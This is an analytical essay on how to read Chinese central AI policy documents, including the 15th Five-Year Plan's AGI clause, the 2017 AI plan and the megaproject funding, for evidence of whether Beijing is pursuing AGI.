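# Reading Chinese central AI policy documents for signs of AGI ambition

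## The question and the people who disagree about it

China's Five-Year Plans set out what the national leadership wants from the economy, science and its own officials. The latest, the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), covers 2026 to 2030. Its passages on artificial intelligence (AI) deal mostly with computing power, data and the use of AI in industry, public services and government. But in one clause of chapter 12, the plan also calls for exploring paths for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which translators render as either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI".

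Readers reacted very differently to those few words. A briefing from the consultancy Trivium China, *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), presented the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of advanced AI, was titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) called the clause the most novel addition to the plan's AI content, but described its framing as deliberately cautious. Since well before the clause appeared, people in Washington, Silicon Valley and the China-watching world have disagreed about whether Beijing is racing to build AGI, and about how much anyone can tell from the documents it publishes.

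### AGI, frontier models and races

AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, but others define it differently. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, calls AGI the company's ultimate goal and sets the threshold at more than 80% of human capabilities, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, means a system that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", as MeriTalk reported. Someone who says China is "pursuing AGI" could mean either of these.

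A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company can train one because it wants to sell cloud services, without having any opinion on whether AGI is possible.

"Race" is the most ambiguous of these words. Alvin Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that in Washington it usually means a contest with a finish line, in which whoever crosses first wins a permanent strategic advantage and the only rational course is to accelerate at home while denying Beijing chips and technology. A government that wants a strong AI industry is competing, but it is not racing in that sense. The 15th plan does use competitive language, directing officials to seize the "commanding heights", a military image for a dominant position, of AI's industrial applications.

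ChinaTalk calls a person or an organisation "AGI-pilled" if they believe that AI will probably surpass people in essentially all relevant domains within years rather than decades. That belief would justify enormous investment now. Leaders might welcome AGI, and fund some research towards it, without expecting it so soon.

Much of the debate also merges three separate questions: what China's leadership wants, what Chinese companies want, and what either can build. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI." This is good evidence about DeepSeek, but Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned in a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology against treating it as evidence of where China as a whole is heading, because Liang has to work within limits on chips, talent and government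 tolerance. Chinese companies also disagree with each other. ChinaTalk quotes Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, saying that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI. What China can build may also differ from what its leaders want. They could want AGI badly and lack the chips for it, or a private laboratory could come close to it while officials focused on factory automation.

### Who issues the documents

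The disputed texts come from two hierarchies, the Communist Party and the state, and the Party ranks higher. The Politburo, some two dozen leaders under Xi Jinping, heads the Party. It meets behind closed doors and then publishes an official summary, called a readout. The larger Central Committee, from which the Politburo is drawn, meets in full session about once a year. On the state side, the State Council is the cabinet, led by Premier Li Qiang, and the National People's Congress is the legislature, which convenes each March. The Party acts before the state. In *Plenums and Plans in China*, Harris (2026) traces the 15th plan to the Central Committee's detailed guidelines, which drew on priorities that Party leaders had already laid out.

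Below the State Council, four bodies matter most for AI. The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy and oversees computing infrastructure and data policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy, the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research, and the Cyberspace Administration licenses generative AI products before the public can use them.

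The central texts and meetings, in order:

- **July 2017.** The State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), with the aim of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- **March 2021.** The National People's Congress adopted the outline of the 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025.
- **April 2023.** A Politburo readout included the disputed term, the first time that China's top leaders had used it.
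- **April 2025.** The Politburo held a study session on AI, where Xi spoke about managing its risks.
- **August 2025.** The State Council told local governments and ministries to spread AI through the economy, society and government, in the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) (the AI+ opinions).
- **October 2025.** The CCP Central Committee (2025) adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan.
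- **March 2026.** The National People's Congress adopted the plan's outline at the close of a session that, as Janes reported, ran from 5 to 12 March. The premier's annual work report, delivered at the same session, leaves AGI out, as the writer Johanna Costigan pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026).

### Two groups of readers

Area specialists train in Chinese language and politics and read official texts in the original. They work at universities, think tanks and consultancies, and their evidence is the wording of a document, the rank of the body that issued it, and how ministries and Party newspapers later use its phrases. Sheehan, for example, takes a finished Chinese regulation and traces its ideas back to the people who first proposed them. When officials were debating how to regulate deepfakes, the technology company Tencent began publishing reports that promoted a friendlier term,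 "deep synthesis". The term entered official discussion and became the title of the regulation. Sheehan concludes that Xi and other senior leaders can stop what they oppose but usually have no views on technical detail. If so, a phrase in a central document is weaker evidence of the leaders' own intentions than it looks, since it may have originated in a company or a university department.

Technologists build, fund or forecast advanced AI, and they judge China mainly by what the technology makes possible. They look at capability trends, chips and what the heads of AI labs say. Many assume that AGI would be decisive, which seems to imply that any serious government must want to get it first.

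The post on LessWrong, a forum of technologists, shows how far apart the two habits are. Its author saw that AGI got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, took AGI to be the most important invention in human history, and concluded that the drafters probably did not understand what they had written. An area specialist would more likely take the half-sentence as a fair measure of Beijing's interest. When a commenter pointed out that the Chinese term is ambiguous, the author conceded that this changed things. Within a few comments, though, the author had made a stronger argument, of the kind an area specialist would make, that Five-Year Plan priorities usually feed into the promotion of provincial leaders, so the clause could commit state resources in a way that the 2017 plan did not.

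The two groups do not each hold a single view, either. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, China specialists at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), see AGI ambition. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*, they said that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found writers using the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They said both countries are "talking the same endgame". A corpus of that size is strong evidence of how people in Chinese AI use the term, but weaker evidence of what the few drafters of a central plan meant by it.

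Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is an exception in the other direction. He did much to persuade Washington that AI would decide its rivalry with China, and early in 2025 he was still predicting AI at the level of the world's top scientists, probably by the end of the decade. In August 2025 he and Selina Xu, a technology analyst who writes about China, published a *New York Times* essay titled "Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I." Extracts in New Savanna's *NYTimes on AI* (2025) include their judgement that China is "far less concerned with creating A.I. powerful enough to surpass humans" than with using what already exists. They pointed to AI inside the WeChat app, hospitals and electric cars, to contests among farmers to improve AI harvesting tools, and to families crowding the exhibits at an AI conference in Shanghai. These examples show enthusiasm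 for applications, but they don't establish whether the state is also funding frontier research, and the essay was mainly a criticism of Silicon Valley.

### Three readings of the same texts

On the application reading, the documents stress applications because Beijing wants them. Xu argued for this reading on the podcast with Sheehan, pointing out that the AI+ opinions do not mention AGI and that they direct officials towards manufacturing, science and governance. She also acknowledged that it is hard to know exactly what the top leaders think. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. They also wrote that the top leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target.

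By September 2026 a version of this reading had reached a general audience. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, described Chinese officials as intent on widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer, and said they aimed to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. The State Council's target is narrower. It calls for an adoption rate above 90% for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. Such errors are common when English commentary cites figures from Chinese texts, and they can make the push to apply AI look even broader than it is.

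On the dual-track reading, Beijing openly pursues applications and frontier research together. CSET argued this in a direct reply to Schmidt, conceding that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but insisting that it "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". CSET points to several routes under way at once: large models of the kind American companies favour, AI modelled on the brain, hybrids that use brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through machines such as robots. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI, so an official passage about putting robots into factories could concern both applications and frontier research. But the planners who fund the robots may want them only for their practical uses.

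Some accounts that emphasize China's focus on AI applications are more compatible with a parallel pursuit of frontier AI than their headlines suggest. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*, for instance, finds that Beijing puts broad deployment ahead of an *exclusive* focus on frontier innovation, which is compatible with pursuing both.

Under the concealment reading, the documents' language about applications hides a state effort to reach AGI first. People raise this more often as a worry than as a finding. The podcast's host, Tristan Harris, asked how outsiders would know if China were secretly putting Manhattan Project-level funding into DeepSeek, whose employees' passports the authorities had reportedly begun to track. Sheehan would not rule out a hidden stockpile of chips in western China, but he thought the public signals and the country's shortage of computing power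 counted against it. Published documents would look almost the same under the application and concealment readings, and another hundred pages about AI in hospitals would fit both. The dual-track reading is easier to check, because an open programme leaves a public record of grants, institutes and named projects.

### What depends on the answer

Major American policies already depend on an answer to this question. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, summarizes the outlook that took hold in Washington as four claims: competition with China is everything, AGI is close, whoever gets there first will probably win, and America's great advantage is its control of the chips needed to train powerful AI. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in 2022, made most sense to people who accepted all four. If China is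 not racing to build AGI, the restrictions need some other justification, and so does the reluctance to cooperate with Beijing on safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also observe that American AI companies cite the Chinese threat when they lobby against regulation, which gives those companies an interest in the view that China is racing. A mistake in the other direction could be harmful too. If the concealment reading were right, a government that took the application language at face value would learn of China's AGI effort late.

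In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the boldest proposal based on the race view. Its top recommendation, out of 32, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. On the day the report was released, The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence for it "threadbare".

The commission can only advise, and people who took AGI seriously soon opposed the idea. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Schmidt argued against a government-backed push of this kind, together with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. They feared it could backfire and preferred deterrence, transparency and international cooperation. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, kept the goal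 of American leadership in AGI but wanted a broad national effort modelled on the Apollo moon programme. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, left out the term AGI, and CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) welcomed the omission. The administration still talked of a race with China.

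## How central documents set priorities in China

Chinese central plans impose few legal duties and set aside hardly any money, but officials, banks and companies act on them because they show which work the leadership intends to reward. Readers need to know who wrote a plan, whom it binds and how those people usually respond before they can infer an AGI programme from it or rule one out.

### Who writes the texts

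On 12 March 2026 the National People's Congress passed both the 15th five-year plan and the Law on National Development Plans, which governs how such plans are made. Earlier plans followed a mixture of custom and written rules, including a 2018 opinion from the Party and the State Council, according to NPC Observer's *Chinese Legislature Revokes Landmark 1985 Delegation of Economic Lawmaking Power* (2026). The law is the first Chinese statute to give detailed roles to Party documents and institutions.

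*Law on National Development Plans* (Wei 2026) includes three drafts of the law alongside the final version. Under the law, the State Council organizes the drafting of a national development plan after the Party's Central Committee has made its recommendations, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) writes the text with other ministries. The drafters must do preliminary research, ask the public for suggestions, and have specialists study the major questions and write up their conclusions. The draft plan goes back to the Party leadership and the State Council before it reaches the legislature.

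A month of online consultation on the 15th plan drew more than 3.11 million responses, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many of them changed the text. The specialists who advise on the plan probably have more influence. But the planning law requires them to keep any state or work secrets they learn, so outsiders seldom find out which adviser supplied which phrase.

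Expert influence is easier to see when the authorities publish a draft first. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration proposed requiring developers of generative AI to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, a requirement no company could have met. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final rules, issued that July, included many of the experts' suggestions, as Singer and Sheehan recount in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025).

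The body that issues a document may not be the one that wrote it. According to Sheehan's September 2025 essay, *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, the NDRC drafted the AI+ opinions that the State Council released. Ministries also use drafting to gain influence at each other's expense. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng, 2020) describes four central agencies fighting for control of AI policy. The 2017 plan placed its implementation office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology, and one commentator whom Zeng cites saw the whole plan as that ministry's attempt to assert its power over high technology. A strong phrase can therefore come from a ministry trying to expand its authority, as well as from a company or a university department.

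### What each kind of document can commit

A document's authority depends first on the rank of its issuer. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) study 3.7 million Chinese policy documents and work reports. They explain that these texts are less permanent than laws, but the chain of command makes them enforceable. A province can add rules to a central directive but cannot override it.

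| Document | Issuer | What it can commit | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision or recommendations | Central Committee | The direction of the whole Party and state | Recommendations for the 15th plan, October 2025 |
| Five-Year Plan outline | State Council drafts, National People's Congress approves | All lower plans for five years, and first call on central funds for its major tasks | 15th plan, March 2026 |
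| State Council plan or opinions | State Council | Ministries and provinces, within one field | The 2017 plan; the AI+ opinions |
| Ministry plan | One or more ministries | Work within the ministry's own field | Industry ministry's three-year AI plan, December 2017 |
| Government Work Report | Premier delivers, National People's Congress approves | The government's agenda for one year | Work report, March 2026 |

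The work report comes last because it covers only a year. Unlike a ministry plan, it is approved by the legislature. The law firm WilmerHale's *China's 2026 Two Sessions* (2026) describes the annual session where the report is delivered as the place where national priorities become the coming year's agenda. The work report is mainly useful for showing which five-year goals the government means to work on now.

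Under the new planning law, central funds go first to the Five-Year Plan's "major strategic tasks", policies and projects, though the legislature votes separately on the budget that provides the money. The law does not specify how prominent an item must be to count as a major task, so it is unclear whether one mentioned only in half a sentence deep in a chapter would qualify.

The law also makes progress on the plan an "important reference" in judging how regions and departments perform. This lends some support to the argument on LessWrong that the AGI clause could matter by affecting officials' careers, although this provision of the law covers institutions and does not mention individual promotions.

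The rank of the body issuing a document is an imperfect guide to the document's importance. Sheehan considers the State Council's AI+ opinions less important than the 2023 rules on generative AI, even though the Cyberspace Administration, which drew up those rules, ranks below the State Council. The rules could keep a product off the market. For months in 2023, the Cyberspace Administration in effect blocked the wide release of Chinese language models, and companies still had to wait for approval afterwards.

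### Call and response

Sheehan calls the usual course of a technology plan "call-and-response". The call is a document from the leadership that sets a grand aim, then lists hundreds of applications to promote and incentives to offer. It resembles an American executive order but is vaguer and has a much larger audience. Officials take it as a sign that they will be rewarded for doing almost anything to advance the technology. Companies and investors look for subsidies and friendly rules, and parents may even consider it when deciding what their children should study.

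Ministries usually respond with narrower plans. Within weeks of the AI+ opinions, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued a plan for AI in energy. Provinces and cities follow, and they do most of the direct spending on firms. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, covers 768,000 industrial policy documents from 2000 to 2022, of which the central government issued only 13%. Subsidies appear in 48% of city policies and 25% of central ones, which rely more on regulation and market access.

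Luo and colleagues find that most central directives let local governments decide whether and when to take part, but that the pressure to follow Beijing has grown. Officials used to win promotion by pioneering their own policies. Since 2013, promotion has gone to those who most actively carry out central ones, and the rate at which localities adopt central initiatives has nearly tripled. Fang, Li and Lu also date the recentralization to 2013 in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, the study behind the Stanford brief.

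Banks and companies respond too. Using tax records, Fang and colleagues found that after a policy singled out an industry for support, its firms received 6% more in subsidies and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to get long-term loans. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reported that major banks were lending more to technology firms as the plan came out, with some aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30%.

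Some firms act before the text is final. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, pointed out in the same forum that the AI company Zhipu had already adapted its models to Chinese chips because doing so had become a practical requirement for winning large public contracts.

After the leadership issues a document, the Party press explains and promotes it. In 2023 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, explained the disputed term for AGI. Shortly after the AI+ opinions appeared, it ran an article on AI-driven science by Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Such articles can settle what a phrase means, but their writers have their own interests. Zhou's laboratory, for example, would benefit from more spending on AI for science.

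### What local officials did with the 2017 plan

Sheehan followed the response to the 2017 plan as it happened and described it in *How China’s Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), an article for the think tank MacroPolo. In English translation, the plan has 530 words on strategic objectives and 6,704 on tasks. Observers abroad focused on the objectives, but a mayor can do little with the aim of leading the world by 2030. The hundreds of tasks, which Sheehan called a wish list, range from swarm intelligence and brain-inspired chips to smart fisheries, so an ambitious official could find something to build.

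Some local commitments were very large. In Nanjing, an economic development zone put 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) into a venture capital fund for AI and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that set up there. The police in Changping, a district of Beijing, spent 2.75 million yuan (about $437,000) on AI software for tracking people through security cameras. An engineering university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI, and officials in the new city of Xiong'an worked with Baidu to demonstrate self-driving vehicles.

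Local officials, not Beijing, designed the Nanjing fund. When the State Council made AI a national priority, it gave them a new way to stand out in evaluations whose exact criteria are secret. Venture funds were already a familiar tool. Chinese governments had been setting them up since 2005, at an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018, and Singer and Sheehan credit the 2017 plan with redirecting that system towards AI. The Changping police may well have wanted better surveillance anyway, but the plan made the purchase easier to justify.

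The Nanjing fund was almost 3,000 times the size of the Changping purchase, yet both were responses to the same document. Together with thousands of other projects, they show how much activity a central document can set off, but they are poor evidence of what the leaders wanted most, because local officials picked projects that suited their own district or career.

Sheehan contrasted this with China's high-speed railways, which central officials planned and state-owned companies built, at a cost of around $360 billion. Some parts of AI policy worked more like the railways, notably the development of Chinese AI chips and the military projects. A state programme to build AGI would need to bring scarce chips and researchers together in one place, so it would probably look more like the chip and military projects than the scattered local ones.

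### What specialists look for in the wording

Readers usually start with the verbs. "Explore" (探索) invites trials without committing anyone to a result. "Encourage" (鼓励) gives permission and suggests a possible reward, but an official who does nothing has not disobeyed an order. "Accelerate" (加快) generally means the work is under way and should go faster.

These are only rules of thumb. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics noted in the DigiChina forum that the 15th plan tells officials to "accelerate" one AI initiative after another. A verb used that often is little help in judging which initiatives matter most. The plan's verb for AGI is "explore", which Triolo says it also uses for building ultra-large computing clusters. Those clusters would be extremely expensive, so "explore" does not mean that an idea is trivial.

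Central documents also use wording that restrains local officials. Local governments had rushed to build data centres to meet their targets, often without checking whether they had enough power or any customers. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure, and Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China takes this to mean that Beijing is reasserting control over where this infrastructure is built.

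An item's position also matters. The AI+ opinions put science first among six areas, which Sheehan takes as a sign that the leaders see the most promise there. But a topic can also be prominent because earlier policy failed to fix a problem. The 14th plan contained a single call to strengthen the role of companies in innovation, while the 15th gives the subject a whole chapter. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at CSET, concluded that the problem had worsened between the two plans.

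Comparing a policy document with its predecessor often reveals more than reading it alone. Commercial spaceflight got one passing mention in the 14th Five-Year Plan but was listed as one of ten "new industries" in the 15th. Mentions of AI rose from six to 52, by Chorzempa's count, but ChatGPT was released between the two plans, and almost any government would have written more about AI by 2026.

Small changes in wording can also matter. Under the drafts of the planning law that Wei compares, the NDRC would prepare an "implementation scheme" (实施方案) for each Five-Year Plan. The final law calls instead for "implementation opinions" (实施意见), which usually give lower officials more discretion.

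Specialists also check whether a text assigns a task to a particular agency, since a task that belongs to nobody is easy to neglect. Numerical targets are also easy to neglect when nobody is responsible for them. The main indicators in a Five-Year Plan have some force because the government has to break them down into annual targets, but many other figures are less binding. In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati treats the adoption targets in the AI+ opinions as signals to officials and firms, and people with Chinese legal training gave Sheehan different answers about what those targets cover.

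### Where the method breaks down

Progress toward the 2017 plan's targets was hard to measure. The plan called for a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, but estimates of the industry's size that year ranged from 40 billion to 160 billion, depending on what was counted as AI. Provinces then competed to set higher targets. Zeng added up the targets of the 11 that had published one and got 344 billion yuan, more than double the national figure, without counting the other 20 provincial-level governments.

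Companies put AI labels on their products to collect subsidies. Zeng quotes a Deloitte estimate that 90% or even 99% of China's AI companies were fake, though the estimate is too loose to rely on.

Officials also relabelled existing plans. Fourteen provinces had announced 20 AI plans in the two years before the State Council issued the national one in July 2017, and many of their later plans continued the old ones under a new heading. Zeng calls this "old wine in a new bottle" and concludes that Beijing mostly adopted what localities had already begun. The count may rest on a broad definition of an AI plan, since Zeng's example from Guangdong is a plan for intelligent manufacturing. Even so, dating local AI policy from July 2017 overstates the State Council's role.

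New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that China's technology giants were also investing heavily in AI well before the government set targets. When the science ministry named four leading companies as a "national team", Sheehan thought the label mostly recognized the position they already held.

Industry can also far exceed a plan. China added around 950 gigawatts of solar power during the 14th Five-Year Plan, which Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University says "eclipsed" what the plan had envisaged. Modest wording in a plan is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese companies will build.

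Finally, local governments respond less to a central call when they lack the money to act on it. They had plenty in 2017, but their income from land sales has since fallen. Sheehan cites figures from the Rhodium Group, a research firm, showing fiscal revenue falling from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Some local governments had stopped paying employees and contractors.

Private investment in Chinese AI companies had also fallen since its 2021 peak of 974 deals worth about $25 billion. In 2024 there were 510 deals worth $8.6 billion. By early September 2025 there had been 507 deals that year, worth $5.7 billion, against roughly $100 billion in the rest of the world. Sheehan thought that plans like the AI+ opinions have most of their effect in the first two years or so, and doubted that the opinions would do as much as their predecessors.

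More money had become available by March 2026, though much of it came from sources other than venture capital. Several Chinese chip designers and the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax had sold shares to the public, and Triolo put bank loans to small and medium-sized technology firms at 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025. That figure covers far more than AI. Loans and stock market listings also help a new company with an unproven idea less than venture capital does. Still, the fall in venture investment alone understates the funding available to Chinese AI companies.

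Some responses to central documents require no funding. For example, the AI+ opinions call for copyright rules "suitable for AI development", and Sheehan expects judges to take note of this when they decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted work.

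## The 2017 plan and the Chinese term for AGI

The AI plan that the State Council released on 20 July 2017 uses *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI, only once. People who think Beijing set out early to build AGI often trace the decision to this plan, and CSET opens a study of Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 by stating that China announced its intent to create AGI in it. Whether the single mention amounts to an announcement depends on where it appears in the plan and what the drafters meant by it.

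### What the plan set out to do

The 2017 plan sets targets for three dates. The table uses the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy.

| Date | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced levels abroad | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
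| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; a capacity to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications all lead the world | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws and ethical norms |

The plan's target for 2030 is for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center". Like the other headline technology targets, this one ranks China against other countries. The targets include little about what AI should be able to do, beyond a hope that AI "with autonomous learning ability" would bring breakthroughs by 2025 and that brain-inspired and other kinds of AI would do so by 2030. A country could lead the world in AI without having AGI. But someone who expects AGI before 2030 will assume that whoever leads by then must have it, and so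 will read the target as an AGI goal even though it doesn't mention AGI.

The 2017 plan emphasizes basic research. It acknowledges that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and calls for priority for research that might "trigger paradigmatic change in AI". It lists eight fields of theory, from big data and swarm intelligence to brain-inspired and quantum computing. The plan also calls for AI in factories, farms, hospitals, courts, care for the elderly and national defence, and predicts that AI will help the authorities detect shifts in the public mood and keep society stable. It treats research, products and industry as a "trinity" to promote together.

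The plan's principles could support more than one way of organizing AI development. One principle is that the market should dominate, with companies choosing technical routes while the government plans, regulates and supports. Another is to use the socialist system's ability to concentrate forces on major undertakings, which would suit a crash programme if the leaders wanted one.

Some of the plan's research aims are bolder than the disputed phrase. They include machines that see and hear better than people, brain-inspired systems with common sense, and "hybrid" intelligence whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The last aim comes closest to AGI in substance, but it concerns people and machines working together, with a human "in the loop".

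### How people read the 2030 goal at the time

A few months later, Sheehan wrote in his MacroPolo article that the goal for 2030 had "turned heads within the global tech elite", and pointed to a keynote that Eric Schmidt had given at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, wrote in his newsletter in July 2017 that the victories of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program at Go had been "China's Sputnik moment" and had helped provoke the plan. Clark, who did not mention AGI, worried that China was about to spend much more on AI while the United States kept cutting its own science budget and risked losing its technical lead.

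Area specialists also took the plan seriously, but they thought it was mainly about China's problems at home. In August 2017, DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* linked the plan to the health costs of an ageing population, traffic in the big cities and the conduct of civil servants. It treated military modernization as one goal among several and called it an error to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination. Paul Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich, writing for New America, called the 2030 goal "attention-grabbing" but described a bureaucracy that was only just "lurching into motion". CNAS (2018) said that accounts of China's rise in AI were often "hyped and sensationalized", but also found that officials at every level were starting to carry out the plan.

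A short discussion on LessWrong shows what a more AGI-minded audience looked for in the plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (fortyeridania, 2017) shared the specialists' analysis there, and the computer engineer Wei Dai then retranslated the plan's passages on AI safety. Chinese uses one word for "safety" and "security", and Wei Dai thought the published translation had chosen "security" by default. Another passage called for international study of "robot alienation", which Wei Dai guessed meant robots developing alien or unaligned values. Another reader passed on a friend's theory that it meant people losing their jobs to robots. Nobody in the thread mentioned the phrase about general AI. That doesn't prove much, since Wei Dai had translated only the safety passages, but the phrase clearly did not strike these readers as an announcement.

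### One item in a box

The phrase is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. It appears in a box headed "Basic Theories", as the last topic under big data intelligence, the first of the eight fields. The topics before it include reasoning, creative AI and decision-making with incomplete information. The plan sets no separate target, date or budget for it.

Translators disagree about this short phrase. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, an essay from a newsletter on Chinese industrial policy, translates it as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories", but argues that the plan mentions AGI only in passing. DigiChina's translators wrote "data-driven common AI data models and theories" in 2017. "Data models" looks like a slip, since the Chinese says "mathematical models". "Common" translates *tongyong* ("general"), but the Chinese does not mark which noun this word modifies, so the drafters may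 have wanted mathematical models of general AI, or general mathematical models of AI. The DigiChina team, who follow Chinese technology policy closely, seem to have read it the second way, in which case the term for AGI does not appear in the plan at all.

"Data-driven" also fits poorly with the AGI reading. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory that explicitly pursues AGI, contrasts its work with data-driven AI. In a 2026 brochure, the institute proposes to reach general AI "in the true sense" through systems that are driven by values and learn large tasks from small amounts of data. Other researchers would disagree, since large language models are highly data-driven and many people now expect them to lead to AGI. But in 2017, "data-driven" was an ordinary description of machine learning.

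The 2017 plan only lists the phrase among dozens of research topics. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published after the AI+ opinions of August 2025, makes the strongest claims for the phrase's importance. According to this article, the plan *defines* new-generation AI to include general AI, and so made it "a core research target and policy horizon". The article also quotes the plan on AI with "strong generalization capabilities", but this is even weaker evidence of AGI ambition. In machine learning, generalization means performing well on data that a model did not see in training, which is necessary even for simple systems such as spam filters.

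After quoting the term for AGI from the 2017 plan, the same article says that AI policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the term by name. The term does appear in the plan. The later statement is also a fair description of the policy, if policy means the goals and instructions that officials would act on. An argument that AGI has been official policy since 2017 needs both statements to be true of policy in that sense, but they would then contradict each other.

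One article argues the opposite and says in its title that the 2017 plan did not include "a goal of building AGI". A commenter cited it in the LessWrong discussion of the 15th plan, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, and summarized it as arguing that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation of the Chinese term. The commenter found this compelling but later added that the phrase seemed ambiguous, and that even going by the article it could refer to something like AGI.

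The article's title also makes a claim about goals, which doesn't depend on the translation. Even if every drafter had AGI in mind, they listed it as a research topic and left it out of the targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, so the title is right about the goals. This doesn't show that the state had no interest in AGI, because governments often fund research on things they have not made into goals.

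### What the science ministry paid for

What officials funded is the best evidence of how they understood the plan's research agenda. According to New America, the plan's implementation office in the Ministry of Science and Technology was also responsible for coordinating large AI "megaprojects". Two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times, in *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030*, that a "multibillion-dollar" initiative was coming to support "moonshot" projects, start-ups and academic research.

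The Ministry of Science and Technology's AI megaproject turned out much smaller. ChinaTalk puts it at about $300 million and describes it as a way to fund dozens of small research projects. The ministry's calls for proposals support this. The first was *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2018年度项目申报指南*, and others followed under the same title for 2020, 2021 and 2022.

| Call | Central funds | Research tasks | Examples |
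|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 million yuan | 16 | New neural networks, causal inference, AI chips |
| 2020 | 560 million yuan | 22 | Speech translation, exam marking, tumour imaging |
| 2021 | 534 million yuan | 21 | Advice for farmers, diagnosis of livestock disease |
| 2022 | 472 million yuan | 16 | Foundation models, AI for science, steelmaking, container ports |

The first three calls come to 1.96 billion yuan (about $300 million), and the fourth brings the total to 2.44 billion yuan (about $360 million). The money was spread thinly across many projects. The 2018 call allowed for up to 39, which would have received an average of 22 million yuan (a little over $3 million) each if the ministry had funded all 39. Each project would last three to five years and could involve up to ten institutions.

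These figures leave out money from companies and local governments. Most of the applied projects had to raise at least two yuan elsewhere for each yuan from the central government, and the 2021 projects on farm advice and livestock disease had to raise four. Basic theory projects generally needed no matching money, so the ministry was prepared to bear the cost of research that companies might not pay for.

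The state also funded AI research outside the megaproject. In 2018 the South China Morning Post's *Here’s what China is doing to boost its artificial intelligence capabilities* reported that the science ministry had awarded 2.73 billion yuan, about $430 million, to at least eight AI-related projects in six months. That is more than all four megaproject calls combined, but "AI-related" was a loose category that included high-performance computing and human organs on chips.

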